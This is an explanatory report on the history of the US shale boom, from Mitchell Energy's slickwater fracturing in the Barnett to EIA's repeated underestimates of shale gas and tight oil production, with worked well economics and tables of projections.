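Fracturing cost more than any other part of a Barnett well, so Mitchell Energy's engineers looked there for savings. In a 1996 experiment, they used so little gel that the fluid should not have carried the sand properly, yet the well was very productive. Union Pacific Resources was already fracturing a tight sandstone in East Texas with large amounts of water and little sand. Mitchell's engineers studied Union Pacific's data and tried the method, known as slickwater fracturing, in the Barnett in May 1997.

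Bowker reports that the first three jobs were only marginally successful. The company kept adjusting the method and adopted it for all its Barnett wells in September 1998. A typical gel job had used about 550,000 gallons of fluid and a million pounds of sand. A typical water job used a million gallons of water and only 50,000 pounds of sand. Bowker puts the saving at 70% of the cost of fracturing, while Wang and Krupnick, citing Steward, put it at about half. Both sources report that the new wells produced at least as much gas as the old ones.

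The effects on neighbouring wells were evidence that water opened a wider network of cracks than gel did. Fracturing a well with gel disturbed another well only if the two lay along the direction in which cracks naturally ran, while fracturing with water disturbed nearby wells in every direction. Over 90% of the wells disturbed by water fracturing later produced more gas than before. The company then fractured its old wells again, which added an average of 0.5 Bcf to what each would produce.

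Mitchell Energy also discovered that it had badly underestimated how much gas the Barnett shale held. A 1991 study with GRI had estimated about 40 Bcf per square mile. The company then expected to recover about 30% of this with its existing well spacing, which left little reason to drill wells closer together. In 1997 Chevron drilled a Barnett well two counties to the south and found much more gas in the rock samples, but soon left the area. Mitchell Energy hired a geologist who knew Chevron's results and took new samples of its own. The new estimate was about 150 Bcf per square mile, partly because it included the upper Barnett, which the company had ignored. Because water was a cheap fracturing fluid, the company could afford to fracture the upper layer too, which raised expected production from a new well to about 1.25 Bcf.

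### Devon and the spread of horizontal drilling, 2002 to 2008

Mitchell Energy drilled more than 800 vertical wells in the Barnett but attempted only four horizontal ones. Two drilled in 1998 worked mechanically but were unprofitable, and the company abandoned the last in 2000 after technical problems. By then George Mitchell was considering selling the company. Devon Energy agreed to buy it in August 2001 and completed the $3.5 billion purchase in January 2002.

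Devon started five horizontal wells in 2002. Three were in areas where vertical wells already worked, and each initially produced gas at more than 3.5 times the average rate of Mitchell Energy's vertical wells from 2000 and 2001. The other two were in places where no rock layer kept the cracks from reaching the water-bearing Ellenburger formation, and where Mitchell Energy had failed to make money. They initially produced gas at 2.5 and 3.3 times the same average. Horizontal drilling therefore raised output in the proven area, which covered only about 250 square miles, and opened up land that companies had considered unprofitable.

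Texas requires companies to report production to the Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, so Devon's results became public in July 2003. That year, 25 other companies applied for more than 100 horizontal well permits. Many of the early horizontal wells disappointed because companies didn't know the local geology well enough. Devon had learned from Mitchell Energy how much 3-D seismic surveys helped and kept this to itself. But in 2003 Republic Energy used a survey to steer a horizontal well and told its competitors, who then began ordering surveys too.

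The number of producing wells in the Barnett rose from about 570 at the end of 1999 to about 3,000 in 2003 and 12,000 in 2008. In 2008, companies added 2,901 horizontal wells and 183 vertical ones.

Companies adapted the same methods to other shales, beginning with the Fayetteville in Arkansas and later including the Haynesville in Louisiana and East Texas and the Marcellus in Appalachia. Bowker warned in 2003 that every shale is different and that methods from one would at first fail in another, as the foam fracturing used in Appalachia had failed in the Barnett. Even so, shale's share of US gas production rose from 1.6% in 2000 to 4.1% in 2005 and 23.1% in 2010.

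### The economics of a shale well

A shale well produces much of its gas early. Its flow typically drops by more than 60% in the first year, according to *A Transient Two−Phase Productivity Forecasting Method in Fractured Nanoporous Shale Gas Reservoirs*. *Nanostructural control of methane release in kerogen* (Ho, Criscenti and Wang, 2016) simulated how gas leaves the organic matter in shale. Free gas in the pores makes up 30% to 47% of what the well can recover, and it escapes quickly under its own pressure. The rest clings to the pore surfaces and comes out slowly as the pressure falls.

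A vertical Barnett well from the mid-1990s shows how this affects profits. It cost $750,000 to $950,000, including $350,000 to $450,000 for fracturing. Take the midpoints, an initial flow of 1 million cubic feet a day and total production of 1 Bcf over 25 years. If the flow never declined, the well would produce 1 Bcf in less than three years. A simple curve that fits both figures is

*q*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + 1.275*t*),

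where *q* is the flow in millions of cubic feet a day and *t* is the time in years. On this curve the flow falls by 56% in the first year, and the well produces about a quarter of its gas in that year and three quarters within ten years.

Gas sold years from now is worth less to a company than gas sold today. If the company wants a return of 10% a year, the well's 1 Bcf is worth as much as 0.63 Bcf sold immediately. The table compares this well with one fractured with water, assuming that water halves the cost of fracturing. For illustration, it also assumes that the landowner receives a fifth of the revenue and that running the well costs 40 cents per thousand cubic feet.

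| | Gel, mid-1990s | Water, about 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling and other costs | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Fracturing | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Production over 25 years (Bcf) | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Production discounted at 10% a year (Bcf) | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Well cost per thousand cubic feet, discounted | $1.34 | $0.82 |
| Break-even price per thousand cubic feet | $2.18 | $1.53 |

The break-even price is the well cost plus the running cost, divided by 0.8, the share of revenue that the company keeps. The average US wellhead price was about $2 in 1998 and 1999, so the gel well would have lost a little money and the water well would have made some. This fits Steward's description of the Barnett as roughly a break-even business after 1995.

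The example leaves out land, taxes and overheads, and later wells were longer and cost more. Wang and Krupnick cite a 2012 estimate by the investment bank Tudor, Pickering, Holt & Co. that, to return 10% a year, wells needed a gas price of $4 in the best part of the Barnett and more than $7 in the Eagle Ford, another Texas shale.

Averages also hide large differences between wells. The Baker Institute (2015) at Rice University described extraordinary variation between shales and within them. Carson (2007) analysed 1,966 horizontal wells in the Barnett for *Revisiting the Barnett Shale* and concluded that many would be only marginally profitable at prices at the time. Rising production alone therefore did not show that the companies were making money.

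### Did the wells get better?

Output per well rose over time. Middleton (2017), in the data set for *The shale gas revolution*, summarises a study of 23 years of production from 20,000 wells. It found that Barnett wells drilled in 2006 produced more on average than those drilled in 1998, and that those drilled in 2014 produced still more. The study attributes a doubling of gas extraction to innovation and what it calls learning by doing, in which companies used what they learned from each well to improve the next.

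In an earlier Los Alamos analysis, *Lessons Learned from 20 Years of Production in the Barnett Shale*, Gupta, Middleton and colleagues (2014) examined about 18,000 wells. They found that a typical 2007 well took seven years to produce 1 Bcf and a typical 2011 well took three. Mitchell Energy had expected its gel wells to take 25 years to produce that much.

But the improvement was uneven. Gupta and colleagues also found that wells from 1994 to 1999 had produced more in total than wells from 2000 to 2006. They suggested that this was because companies had fractured many of the older wells again, using newer methods. A sceptical analysis quoted by Energy Bulletin argued that the best areas of the Barnett were small and that its wells had become worse over time.

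Both could be true of different periods and places. When companies move beyond the best areas, average output per well can fall even if their methods improve, and when prices are low they may drill only their best sites, which raises the average without any learning. Output per well is also an imperfect measure of progress because a horizontal well costs more than a vertical one. The early comparison between gel and water is stronger evidence of better technology, because the same company used both in the same field and the cheaper method produced at least as much gas.

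### What caused the boom

Wang and Krupnick conclude that several causes came together in the early 2000s and that technology was the most important. They don't try to measure how much each cause contributed, because nobody can observe what would have happened without any one of them. The timing of events still gives some evidence about what started the boom and what helped it spread.

The federal government's role is the most disputed. During the gas shortages of the 1970s, the government began funding research on shale and other unconventional gas. The Department of Energy spent $137 million (in 1999 dollars) on its Eastern Gas Shales Program between 1978 and 1992. From 1980, producers of unconventional gas could also claim a tax credit. It was worth up to 94 cents per thousand cubic feet for some types of shale gas in 1992, when the average price of gas was around $2.

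The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, argues in *Where the Shale Gas Revolution Came From* (2012) that the federal government played a large role. It points out that federal agencies developed early methods of fracturing shale and shared the cost of demonstrations, including a horizontal well fractured in several stages in West Virginia in 1986. National laboratories did much of the early work on microseismic mapping. The Department of Energy also helped pay for a huge fracturing job by Mitchell Energy in a tight sandstone in 1978 or 1979 (accounts differ), and the company later used what it had learned in the Barnett Shale.

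In 2001 the National Research Council credited the shale programme with half of the additional shale gas that companies had produced in the Appalachians, but only 10% of that in the Barnett's basin, which the programme had not covered. It also judged that the department had played little or no part in developing horizontal drilling and 3-D seismic imaging. The oil industry had developed both mainly to find and produce oil.

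The history of the Barnett also suggests that the government played a smaller role. Foam worked in the Appalachians but not in Texas, and the microseismic tests that Mitchell Energy ran with a national laboratory and GRI in 1995 and 1997 failed. GRI's low estimate of the gas in the rock probably slowed the company. The federal programme had found that productive shale needed open natural cracks, but by 1986 Mitchell Energy had concluded that the Barnett didn't need them. The slickwater method came from another private company. When the tax credit ended for new wells after 1992, drilling for unconventional gas fell across the country, but Mitchell Energy more than doubled the number of Barnett wells it drilled each year.

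How much the government contributed depends partly on whether the Gas Research Institute (GRI) counts as government. The gas industry founded it, but a federally approved surcharge on gas funded it. It is harder to say whether Mitchell Energy would have persisted without the public work on shale. Its engineers read the federal reports and used the Appalachian shales as their first model, though much of that model turned out to be wrong. Federal research probably made it easier to start in the Barnett and later helped companies improve their horizontal wells. There is little evidence that it produced the cost reduction of 1997 and 1998.

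Some researchers think the government also contributed to the boom's later growth. Earth Track's *How subsidies aided the US shale oil and gas boom* analyzes two decades of investment data and finds that subsidies increased the returns companies could expect from new wells. Higher expected returns would help explain how much companies drilled after 2000, but not how they learned to produce the gas.

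High gas prices sped up the boom. At $3.85, the average wellhead price in 2000 and 2001, even the gel well in the worked example would have earned back about twice its cost, and the price was above $5 for most of 2003 to 2008. So high prices alone might have made the best part of the Barnett profitable. But Mitchell Energy switched from gel to water for fracturing when prices were low, and higher prices had brought little extra gas from conventional fields. Without cheaper fracturing and horizontal wells, companies would have had far less land on which to drill profitably.

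Private ownership of minerals let companies profit from discoveries they could not patent or keep secret for long. In most countries the state owns underground gas, but in the United States a company can lease the rights cheaply from landowners, prove that the gas is profitable, and then sell the leases at a higher price. Mitchell Energy did this. Its engineers wanted to bring in the Gas Research Institute in late 1987, but George Mitchell delayed until 1990 because publicity might have raised the price of land he still wanted to lease. By September 2008, producers reported paying landowners in the southern Barnett counties signing bonuses of up to $28,000 an acre.

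Independent gas producers took the early risks, but they weren't small companies. Wang and Krupnick argue that the smallest producers couldn't afford years of experiments, while the major oil companies had more attractive projects elsewhere. Chevron left the Barnett in 1997, and none of the 44 companies operating there in 2003 was a major. George Mitchell held 70% of the votes in his company, so other shareholders could not easily make him stop experimenting.

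Open pipelines and easy credit probably did more to spread the boom than to start it. By the early 1990s, federal regulators had required interstate pipelines to carry gas for any producer on equal terms. This helped the newcomers of the 2000s, but until 1995 Mitchell Energy sold its gas under its old contract with a single pipeline company. Bui argues that loose monetary policy after the technology bubble of the early 2000s helped finance shale drilling. Investors financed a great deal of drilling once the boom was under way, but Mitchell Energy had developed the Barnett before then. According to Wang and Krupnick, the company raised money despite its losses on shale, not because of its prospects there.

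### What was public by 2003 and 2006

Mitchell Energy had kept quiet about the Barnett while it was leasing land, but from 2000 it advertised the potential to attract a buyer. By the end of 2003, the following information was available to anyone who followed the industry:

- **The sale to Devon.** A large, established gas producer had paid $3.5 billion for a company whose main source of growth was the Barnett.
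- **Production.** The Barnett's main field produced 80 million cubic feet a day in January 2000 and more than 560 million in 2003. Bowker reported in a geological bulletin that year that it had become the largest gas field in Texas by monthly output.
- **Reserves and resources.** Companies had booked more than 2.5 Tcf of proved reserves in the field. Devon had publicly reported about 150 Bcf of gas per square mile, more than three times the earlier published estimate.
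- **Horizontal wells.** State records showed the results of Devon's first five wells from July 2003, and the rush of permit applications that followed.

The same sources also contained reasons for caution. At 560 million cubic feet a day, the field supplied only about 1% of US gas. Five wells were a small sample. Bowker wrote that he knew of no profitable wells in the parts of the Barnett where nothing stopped the cracks from reaching water, though he suggested that cheaper horizontal wells might solve the problem.

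In 1992 the National Petroleum Council left the Barnett out of its national estimate because it knew too little about the formation. The US Geological Survey (USGS)'s *Assessment of Undiscovered Oil and Gas Resources* (2004) gave an average estimate of 26.2 Tcf of undiscovered gas there, more than the whole country produced in a year. That estimate relied entirely on vertical wells (USGS, 2015), so it did not include the effect of horizontal drilling.

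Companies were switching quickly to horizontal drilling by 2005, when they added more horizontal than vertical wells in the Barnett. The field had about 6,600 producing wells by the end of 2006. *Shale Gas Is Not A Revolution* (2024) puts production from the Barnett, the Fayetteville and other shales at more than 4 billion cubic feet per day in late 2006, or about 8% of US gas production.

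## 2008 to 2018: how the gas projections were revised

In AEO2008, EIA projected that shale gas production would reach 2.2 Tcf in 2030. Companies already produced about 3.4 Tcf in 2009 and 4.87 Tcf in 2010, up from 0.39 Tcf in 2000, according to EIA's *Shale gas is a global phenomenon* (2011). EIA raised its projection for 2030 to 14.2 Tcf in AEO2013 and 26.9 Tcf in AEO2018, about twelve times the AEO2008 figure.

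An older projection, in AEO2004, missed by a similar factor. EIA expected about 1 Tcf of shale gas production in 2015, but companies produced more than 15 Tcf. When it made the projection, EIA still expected most unconventional gas to come from coal seams and tight sandstone.

Shale gas production was growing too fast for small annual corrections to the projections to keep up. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2011* reports that production grew 17% a year between 2000 and 2006 and 48% a year between 2006 and 2010. At 48% a year, production doubles in about 21 months.

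Total gas production followed the same pattern. These are the Reference case projections for 2020, in Tcf, from the 2022 retrospective by EIA:

| Edition | Dry gas production | Net imports |
|---|---|---|
| AEO2009 | 19.6 | 1.9 |
| AEO2010 | 20.0 | 2.6 |
| AEO2011 | 23.4 | 1.9 |
| AEO2012 | 25.1 | 0.4 |
| AEO2013 | 26.6 | −0.1 |
| AEO2014 | 29.1 | −1.9 |
| AEO2015 | 28.8 | −2.6 |
| AEO2016 | 30.6 | −2.9 |
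| AEO2017 | 30.8 | −3.4 |
| AEO2018 | 32.7 | −3.6 |
| Actual | 33.5 | −2.7 |

All ten production projections were too low. EIA raised its projection most in AEO2011 and AEO2014, and hardly changed it in some other years. AEO2013 was the first edition in which EIA expected net exports by 2020. From AEO2016 on, it slightly overestimated them because Americans used more gas than it had projected.

### How EIA estimates shale gas

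For each shale, EIA calculates the unproved part of the technically recoverable gas as

*R* = *A* × *n* × *u* × *s* × *E*,

where *A* is the land area, *n* is the number of wells per square mile, *u* is the share of the area that nobody has tested, *s* is the share with potential, and *E* is the gas that an average well will produce over 30 years. Because these terms multiply, moderate changes in two or three of them can change the result several times over.

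The output of a well, *E*, is especially hard to estimate when a shale is new. EIA fits a hyperbolic decline curve to the production of existing wells. The standard form is

*q*(*t*) = *q*₀ / (1 + *bDt*)^(1/*b*),

where *q*₀ is the initial flow, *D* is the initial rate of decline and *b* determines how quickly the decline slows. Suppose a well's flow falls by 65% in its first year. Curves with *b* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 both fit that, and their totals for the first year are within 5% of each other. Over 30 years, the well with *b* = 1 produces 57% more gas. An analyst with only a year of data could not easily tell which curve was right.

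The best areas of a shale, which the industry calls sweet spots, can yield up to ten times as much per well as the poorer ones. In AEO2012, EIA assumed yields of 0.02 to 7.80 billion cubic feet per well for the Marcellus Shale.

The assumed output per well affects both the estimated size of the resource and the cost per unit of gas. A poor well costs nearly as much to drill as a good one, so when EIA halved the output of every well in one AEO2012 case, the cost per unit nearly doubled. EIA found that output per well usually affects projected production more than any other term in the formula.

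### The Marcellus Shale

The Marcellus lies under more than 100,000 square miles of Appalachia. The industry had long known it contained gas, but before 2008 few people thought there was enough to deserve much attention. In 2002 the USGS estimated the recoverable gas at 0.8 to 3.7 Tcf, with a mean of 1.9 Tcf. Most of the data for that estimate came from vertical wells in West Virginia.

In 2003 Range Resources, a gas producer, drilled an unsuccessful well into a sandstone below the Marcellus shale in Pennsylvania. Its geologists noticed that the Marcellus resembled the Barnett shale in Texas. The company fractured the Marcellus in late 2004, using techniques from Texas, and the well began producing in 2005. Companies drilled four Marcellus wells in Pennsylvania that year and 1,446 in 2010.

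Forecasters knew that companies were drilling, but they couldn't see how much gas most of the wells produced. Texas had made the results of Devon's first horizontal wells public within about a year, but Pennsylvania kept the output of individual wells confidential for five years. In WHYY's *USGS natural gas figures change*, USGS geologist Jim Coleman said his team needed these figures and couldn't finish its assessment until the state changed the law in March 2010.

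Companies were about to produce more gas from the Marcellus than the USGS had estimated it held. EIA could not wait for the USGS to revise its estimate, so it hired a consultant, INTEK, to make new estimates for AEO2011. EIA's *Review of Emerging Resources* describes INTEK's work on 20 shale formations, which included an estimate of 410 Tcf for the undeveloped Marcellus.

The USGS published its own reassessment, *Assessment of Undiscovered Oil and Gas Resources of the Devonian Marcellus Shale* (Coleman, Milici and colleagues, 2011), in August 2011. Its average estimate was 84 Tcf, 44 times the 2002 figure, with a range of 43 to 144 Tcf. Even with the newly released data, the USGS did not think it had enough to estimate the output of Marcellus wells directly, so it used wells in other shales as a guide.

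So within nine months, one federal agency had published 410 Tcf and another 84. Resources for the Future, a research organisation, attributed the resulting confusion to misunderstandings about how the two agencies classify resources. But for shale gas, EIA considers its "unproved" resources comparable to the USGS's "undiscovered" ones, and for AEO2012 it cut its own estimate to 141 Tcf. It adopted the USGS's assumptions about area and well spacing but kept a higher output per well:

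| Marcellus assumption | AEO2011 | AEO2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Land per well (acres) | 80 | 132 |
| Wells per square mile | 8 | 4.8 |
| Share of area with potential | 34% | 18% |
| Average output per well (Bcf) | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Estimated resource (Tcf) | 410 | 141 |

For 100,000 square miles of undrilled land, the formula gives roughly 440 Tcf with the AEO2011 assumptions and 135 Tcf with the AEO2012 assumptions, close to the published figures. Nearly all of the cut came from assuming fewer wells on less land. *Estimates Clash for How Much Natural Gas in the United States* (Inman, 2012) reported that EIA had also lowered expected output in the most heavily drilled area from 3.5 to about 2 Bcf per well. But the average across the whole formation barely changed.

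Terry Engelder, a geologist at Pennsylvania State University, thought the new estimate was too low. In 2009 he had estimated that the Marcellus could eventually yield 489 Tcf. He told Inman that the USGS had divided the formation into thousands of parcels and assumed that only 37% of them would produce significant amounts of gas. His own estimate relied on about 50 wells. When he checked it against newer data from 16 counties, half did better than he had predicted and half did worse. John Staub, an energy analyst at EIA, pointed out that even the 3,000 wells behind EIA's estimate were not many for such a large area.

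Later evidence favoured a higher figure than the USGS gave in 2011. In 2019 the USGS estimated 214 Tcf for the Marcellus and the deeper Utica Shale together, up from about 122 Tcf in its earlier assessments, even though the new figure excluded the large amount of gas companies had produced since. By December 2018 the Marcellus was producing more than 21 Bcf/d. At that rate, three months of production would equal the whole 2002 estimate.

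### Why the revisions came in steps

The revisions were uneven partly because important data arrived in batches, as the Marcellus shows. The USGS published its first two Marcellus assessments nine years apart, and before 2011 it had never assessed the shale gas and tight oil in four other basins that mattered to EIA. A new assessment, a consultant's report or a change in a state's disclosure rules could change several assumptions at once.

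The largest revision came in AEO2011. Farm and Dairy's *Energy outlook projects growing reliance on natural gas from shale* reported that EIA had raised its estimate of unproved shale gas by 474 Tcf in a year, to 827 Tcf, and that the increase roughly doubled projected shale gas production in 2035. The AEO2010 estimate was therefore about 353 Tcf, less than INTEK's estimate for the Marcellus alone.

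EIA also revised the output of individual wells, in both directions. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2012* (2012) gives these averages, in Bcf per well:

| Shale | AEO2010 | AEO2011 | AEO2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcellus | 0.49 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| Haynesville | 4.59 | 3.58 | 2.67 |
| Eagle Ford | 2.19 | 2.63 | 2.36 |
| Fayetteville | 1.82 | 2.03 | 1.30 |
| Woodford (Arkoma Basin) | 2.85 | 4.06 | 1.97 |

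In AEO2012 all five averages fell, and EIA's estimate of unproved shale gas fell from 827 to 482 Tcf. Yet projected shale gas production in 2035 rose from 12.2 Tcf in AEO2011 to 13.6 Tcf. EIA explained that the projection is not affected by removing gas from the estimate if it would have been too expensive to produce before 2035. Even 482 Tcf was enough to supply 13.6 Tcf a year for 35 years. The cut in the estimate was therefore poor evidence about future production.

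EIA's method also delayed its revisions. Its resource estimates assume current techniques, and it re-estimates output per well from wells that have already been producing for some time. When companies found a better way to fracture the rock, the benefit appeared in later editions, once the new wells had a production record. EIA made some allowance for future progress, but companies improved faster than it assumed. It added new shales late for similar reasons. The Utica, for example, had no well estimate in AEO2010 or AEO2011.

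In June 2011, the New York Times was investigating whether companies had exaggerated their shale gas. In reply to its questions, the director of EIA's office for petroleum and natural gas analysis wrote that recent Reference cases had been more likely to understate unconventional oil and gas than to overstate them (Schaal 2011). He also listed sources behind the estimates, including well records, contractors, company presentations and press reports. EIA kept revising its figures to match new data, but it did not add an allowance for its past underestimates, and the projections for 2020 in the next seven editions were also too low.

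The later revisions depended less on discovering that a shale was large. In AEO2016, EIA projected 22% more shale gas production between 2014 and 2040 than it had a year earlier, even though it assumed gas prices about 20% lower. This implies that EIA now expected the gas to cost much less to produce. By AEO2018, its central projection for 2030 was well above the 20.5 Tcf it had projected for 2035 in its most optimistic AEO2012 shale case. That case assumed 50% more output per well and closer well spacing.

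### The error in gas prices

EIA's price projections missed by even more than its production projections. The table shows how far the Reference case price of gas for power plants was above or below the actual price, after adjusting for inflation, according to EIA:

| Edition | 2008 | 2012 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEO2005 | −43% | 55% | 87% | 86% | 199% | 52% |
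| AEO2009 | 0% | 73% | 104% | 118% | 260% | 86% |
| AEO2013 | – | −2% | 26% | 49% | 137% | 21% |
| AEO2015 | – | – | 47% | 55% | 192% | 56% |

AEO2005 projected a 2020 gas price of $5.20 per million Btu in 2003 dollars, and AEO2009 projected $7.03 in 2007 dollars. Power companies actually paid $2.40. EIA had more evidence about shale in 2009 than in 2005, but the average price had just reached $9.02 in 2008. EIA's method also tied gas prices to oil prices, which it expected to stay high. It weakened that link in AEO2011, partly because shale gas had increased supply.

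The errors for 2020 are larger than usual because gas was unusually cheap during the pandemic. Even AEO2001, published when EIA expected plentiful gas, projected a 2020 price that was 123% too high. In 2021 the price doubled and the errors shrank. But before the pandemic, from 2015 to 2019, the price projected in AEO2005 still averaged about twice the actual price.

Low prices did not reduce drilling as much as forecasters might have expected. Schaal gave several reasons why production kept growing after prices fell in 2008. Some companies had sold future gas at fixed prices, and others had to start producing within a few years or lose their leases. In some areas, oil or other valuable liquids from the same wells paid for the drilling. Foreign partners also invested, partly to learn the technology.

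### LNG terminals and power plants

Companies that had prepared to import LNG were left with terminals they hardly needed. By March 2012, Inman reported, the industry was considering expensive new facilities to export gas, and EIA expected exports to begin in 2016. In February 2016, Cheniere Energy shipped its first export cargo from Sabine Pass, where it had opened an import terminal in 2008. Exports began from Cove Point in 2018 and from Freeport and Elba Island in 2019.

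The owners could reuse their docks, storage tanks and pipeline connections, so they did not lose everything they had spent. But to export gas they had to add liquefaction plants, which are far more expensive than import terminals. EIA's October 2025 *Short-Term Energy Outlook* forecast that companies would add another 5 Bcf/d of export capacity, more than the combined import capacity of the Freeport and Cameron Parish terminals in AEO2006.

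Cheap gas also displaced coal. In AEO2011, EIA projected that coal's share of electricity generation would fall only from 45% in 2009 to 43% in 2035, while gas would rise from 23% to 25%. By 2018, gas supplied more than 35%. Power companies could switch quickly because they choose which plants to run each day, largely based on fuel costs, and they already had many gas-fired plants built around 2000.

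Coal declined for reasons besides shale gas. EIA attributes the fall in the mid-2010s to cheap shale gas, but says environmental regulations contributed to plant closures in the 2020s. The AEO2011 Reference case left out rules that the government had not yet finalised. Between 2006 and 2021, projections of coal-fired generation were off by an average of 49%, and 98% of them were too high.

### David Hughes's critique

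While EIA was raising its projections, some critics argued that they were already too high. David Hughes, a geoscientist who had worked for the Geological Survey of Canada for 32 years, made the most detailed case. He published his analyses with the Post Carbon Institute, a think tank. His *Shale Gas Reality Check* (2015) compared AEO2015 with forecasts he had made in 2014 from production data for seven major shales.

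Hughes started from how quickly production falls. A typical shale well lost 75% to 85% of its flow in three years, and a whole field lost 30% to 45% a year without new drilling. If fields producing 15 Tcf a year declined at that rate, companies would have to replace 4.5 to 6.8 Tcf every year to keep production level, about as much shale gas as the country produced in 2010.

He then argued that replacing it would become harder. Companies drill their best areas first, so later wells produce less and need higher prices. They can drill only so many wells in each shale before the wells start taking gas from one another. Longer wells and better fracturing had raised output, but Hughes thought these improvements were bringing diminishing returns and could not make up for poor rock. In the Barnett, the oldest of the major shale fields, the average output of new wells had fallen by about 17% since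 2011.

On this basis, he calculated that AEO2015 overstated production from the seven shales between 2014 and 2040 by 50%. The differences varied greatly:

| Shale | AEO2015 compared with Hughes's forecast, 2014 to 2040 |
|---|---|
| Haynesville | 174% higher |
| Eagle Ford | 64% higher |
| Barnett | 59% higher |
| Fayetteville | 45% higher |
| Bakken | 35% higher |
| Marcellus | 22% higher |
| Woodford | 9% higher |

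Hughes also objected to how much EIA's figures changed. Between AEO2014 and AEO2015, EIA raised its projection of production from the Marcellus by 20% and cut its projection for the Fayetteville by 31%. He thought the geology was too well known by then to justify such changes, and complained that EIA did not explain them. His lower forecasts had some support from the University of Texas, which had studied four of the shales and was also less optimistic than EIA.

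By the end of 2016, he seemed to have evidence that the boom was ending. Resilience's *2016 Shale Gas Reality Check* (2016) summarised his latest findings that shale gas production had fallen by 4.7% since February, that every major shale had passed its peak, and that production was down by 38% in the Barnett and 52% in the Haynesville. The AEO2016 projection was now 83% above his forecast.

Total US dry gas production then rose from 26.7 Tcf in 2016 to 30.6 Tcf in 2018 and 33.7 Tcf in 2019. Production from the Marcellus, which Hughes had included among the shales past their peak, grew from 14.4 Bcf/d in 2015 to more than 21 Bcf/d in December 2018. The projections for 2021 in the three editions he had criticised were too low, by 13% in AEO2014, 15% in AEO2015 and 9% in AEO2016.

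Hughes's forecasts run to 2040, so he could still be right that companies will run short of good places to drill. But he was wrong that production had peaked, and EIA had already accounted for the steep decline of individual wells. Schaal had described in 2011 how EIA modelled it, and in AEO2012 EIA assumed that a Haynesville well would produce 95% of its gas in the first four years. Hughes and EIA mainly disagreed about whether companies could keep replacing that gas at low prices. Hughes expected progress in drilling to slow, but it did not slow enough to stop them from doing so.

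Hughes also seems to have read too much into the 2016 fall in production. Companies had sharply cut drilling when prices fell. In the Marcellus, active rigs dropped from 143 in January 2012 to 63 in June 2015. A fall in production after such a cut could mean the good sites were running out, or only that companies were waiting for better prices. Hughes himself noted that much of the gas in the Eagle Ford and the Bakken came from wells drilled for oil, so its production also depended on the oil price.

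## 2010 to 2019: the second miss, in tight oil

US crude oil production fell from 2,499 million barrels in 1993 to 1,830 million in 2008, according to EIA. By 2019 it had risen to 4,471 million barrels, or 12.2 million barrels a day, because companies had started using the shale gas method to produce oil. EIA underestimated this growth by more than it had the growth in gas, even in forecasts it published after the shale gas boom had begun.

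### From gas to oil

EOG Resources, a gas producer based in Houston, was one of the companies that moved the method to oil. Petroleum News reports that EOG had fractured horizontal oil wells in several stages in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico as early as 2000. But the company still earned most of its money from gas and had done well in the Barnett Shale.

*EOG's big gamble on shale oil* (Birger, 2011) explains why the company turned from gas to oil. Mark Papa, EOG's chief executive, calculated that the Barnett, the Haynesville and other new shale fields would produce more gas than the US market could absorb. Companies couldn't easily ship the surplus overseas. Papa said EOG had built its business on the assumption that North American gas production was in permanent decline, and took about a year to recognise that this was no longer true. He then had his scientists search 70 years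 of drilling records for shales where drillers had found oil but couldn't produce it. They ranked the Bakken, in North Dakota, first.

In May 2006 EOG drilled a horizontal well near Parshall, North Dakota. The crew drilled down 9,100 feet, then turned sideways into a 40-foot layer of porous, oily rock between two layers of shale. They had planned to drill 5,000 feet horizontally but stopped after 1,800 because they were hitting so much oil and gas. The well produced 450 to 500 barrels a day, about five times EOG's best-case estimate. The state's production rose from 95,000 barrels a day in 2005 to 360,000 in mid-2011.

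Shale gas had pushed down gas prices, which gave other companies a reason to follow and move their rigs and crews from gas to oil. A barrel of oil contains about 5.8 million Btu of energy. At the prices EIA reports, power companies paid about $48 for that much energy as gas in 2005, and refiners paid $49 for a barrel of imported oil. In 2012, the same amount of energy cost $20 as gas and $101 as oil.

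The method spread faster than it had for gas. Papa estimated that 70% of what EOG's crews had learned in the Bakken also applied to the Eagle Ford in Texas and to other oil shales. EOG's output in the Eagle Ford rose from nothing to 23,000 barrels of oil a day in less than 18 months. Pipelines were a bottleneck in North Dakota, so producers began shipping oil by rail in 2008 and were moving 500,000 barrels a day that way four years later, according to Petroleum News. The Permian, where companies had produced conventional oil for decades, later became the largest source of tight oil. Bui puts its output at about 6 million barrels a day in June 2024, compared with about 1.2 million in the Bakken and nearly 1 million in the Eagle Ford.

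### Why many in the industry doubted it

Oil flows less easily than gas because it is more viscous. If oil is 20 times as viscous, it flows through the same rock at the same pressure at a twentieth of the rate by volume. Even gas had barely flowed from shale without fracturing.

Investors had a cruder version of this objection. Birger reports that the conventional wisdom was that oil molecules were too large to pass through the cracks that fracturing opens. Papa replied that the cracks were wide enough and that grains of sand would hold them open. One money manager told him that six or seven rival companies had recently visited and all thought EOG was making a mistake.

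The Parshall well was good but not conclusive evidence against the objection. EOG had drilled it into a porous layer between the shales, where oil moves more easily than in shale, and one well can't establish much about a whole region. Still, the doubts lasted well after the results became known, and lease prices show how strong they were. EOG leased 600,000 acres in North Dakota at an average of $190 an acre and 595,000 acres in the Eagle Ford at about $450. By 2011, according to Papa, similar land cost $800 to $6,000 an acre in the Bakken and up to $20,000 in the Eagle Ford.

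### EIA's projections of crude oil production

In AEO2005, EIA expected any growth in oil production to come from deep water in the Gulf of Mexico. It thought onshore oil was more depleted and that technology had less room to improve there. It projected that onshore production in the lower 48 states, which includes the Bakken, the Eagle Ford and the Permian, would be 2.03 million barrels a day in 2025 if oil prices were low and 2.16 million if they were high.

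The table shows Reference case projections of US crude oil production from the 2022 retrospective by EIA, in millions of barrels:

| Edition | 2012 | 2015 | 2019 | Error for 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEO2005 | 2,123 | 2,006 | 1,916 | −57% |
| AEO2008 | 2,168 | 2,247 | 2,285 | −49% |
| AEO2010 | 1,999 | 2,108 | 2,211 | −51% |
| AEO2012 | 2,094 | 2,244 | 2,425 | −46% |
| AEO2013 | 2,312 | 2,660 | 2,750 | −38% |
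| AEO2014 | – | 3,299 | 3,507 | −22% |
| AEO2016 | – | 3,440 | 3,352 | −25% |
| AEO2018 | – | – | 3,809 | −15% |
| Actual | 2,370 | 3,442 | 4,471 | |

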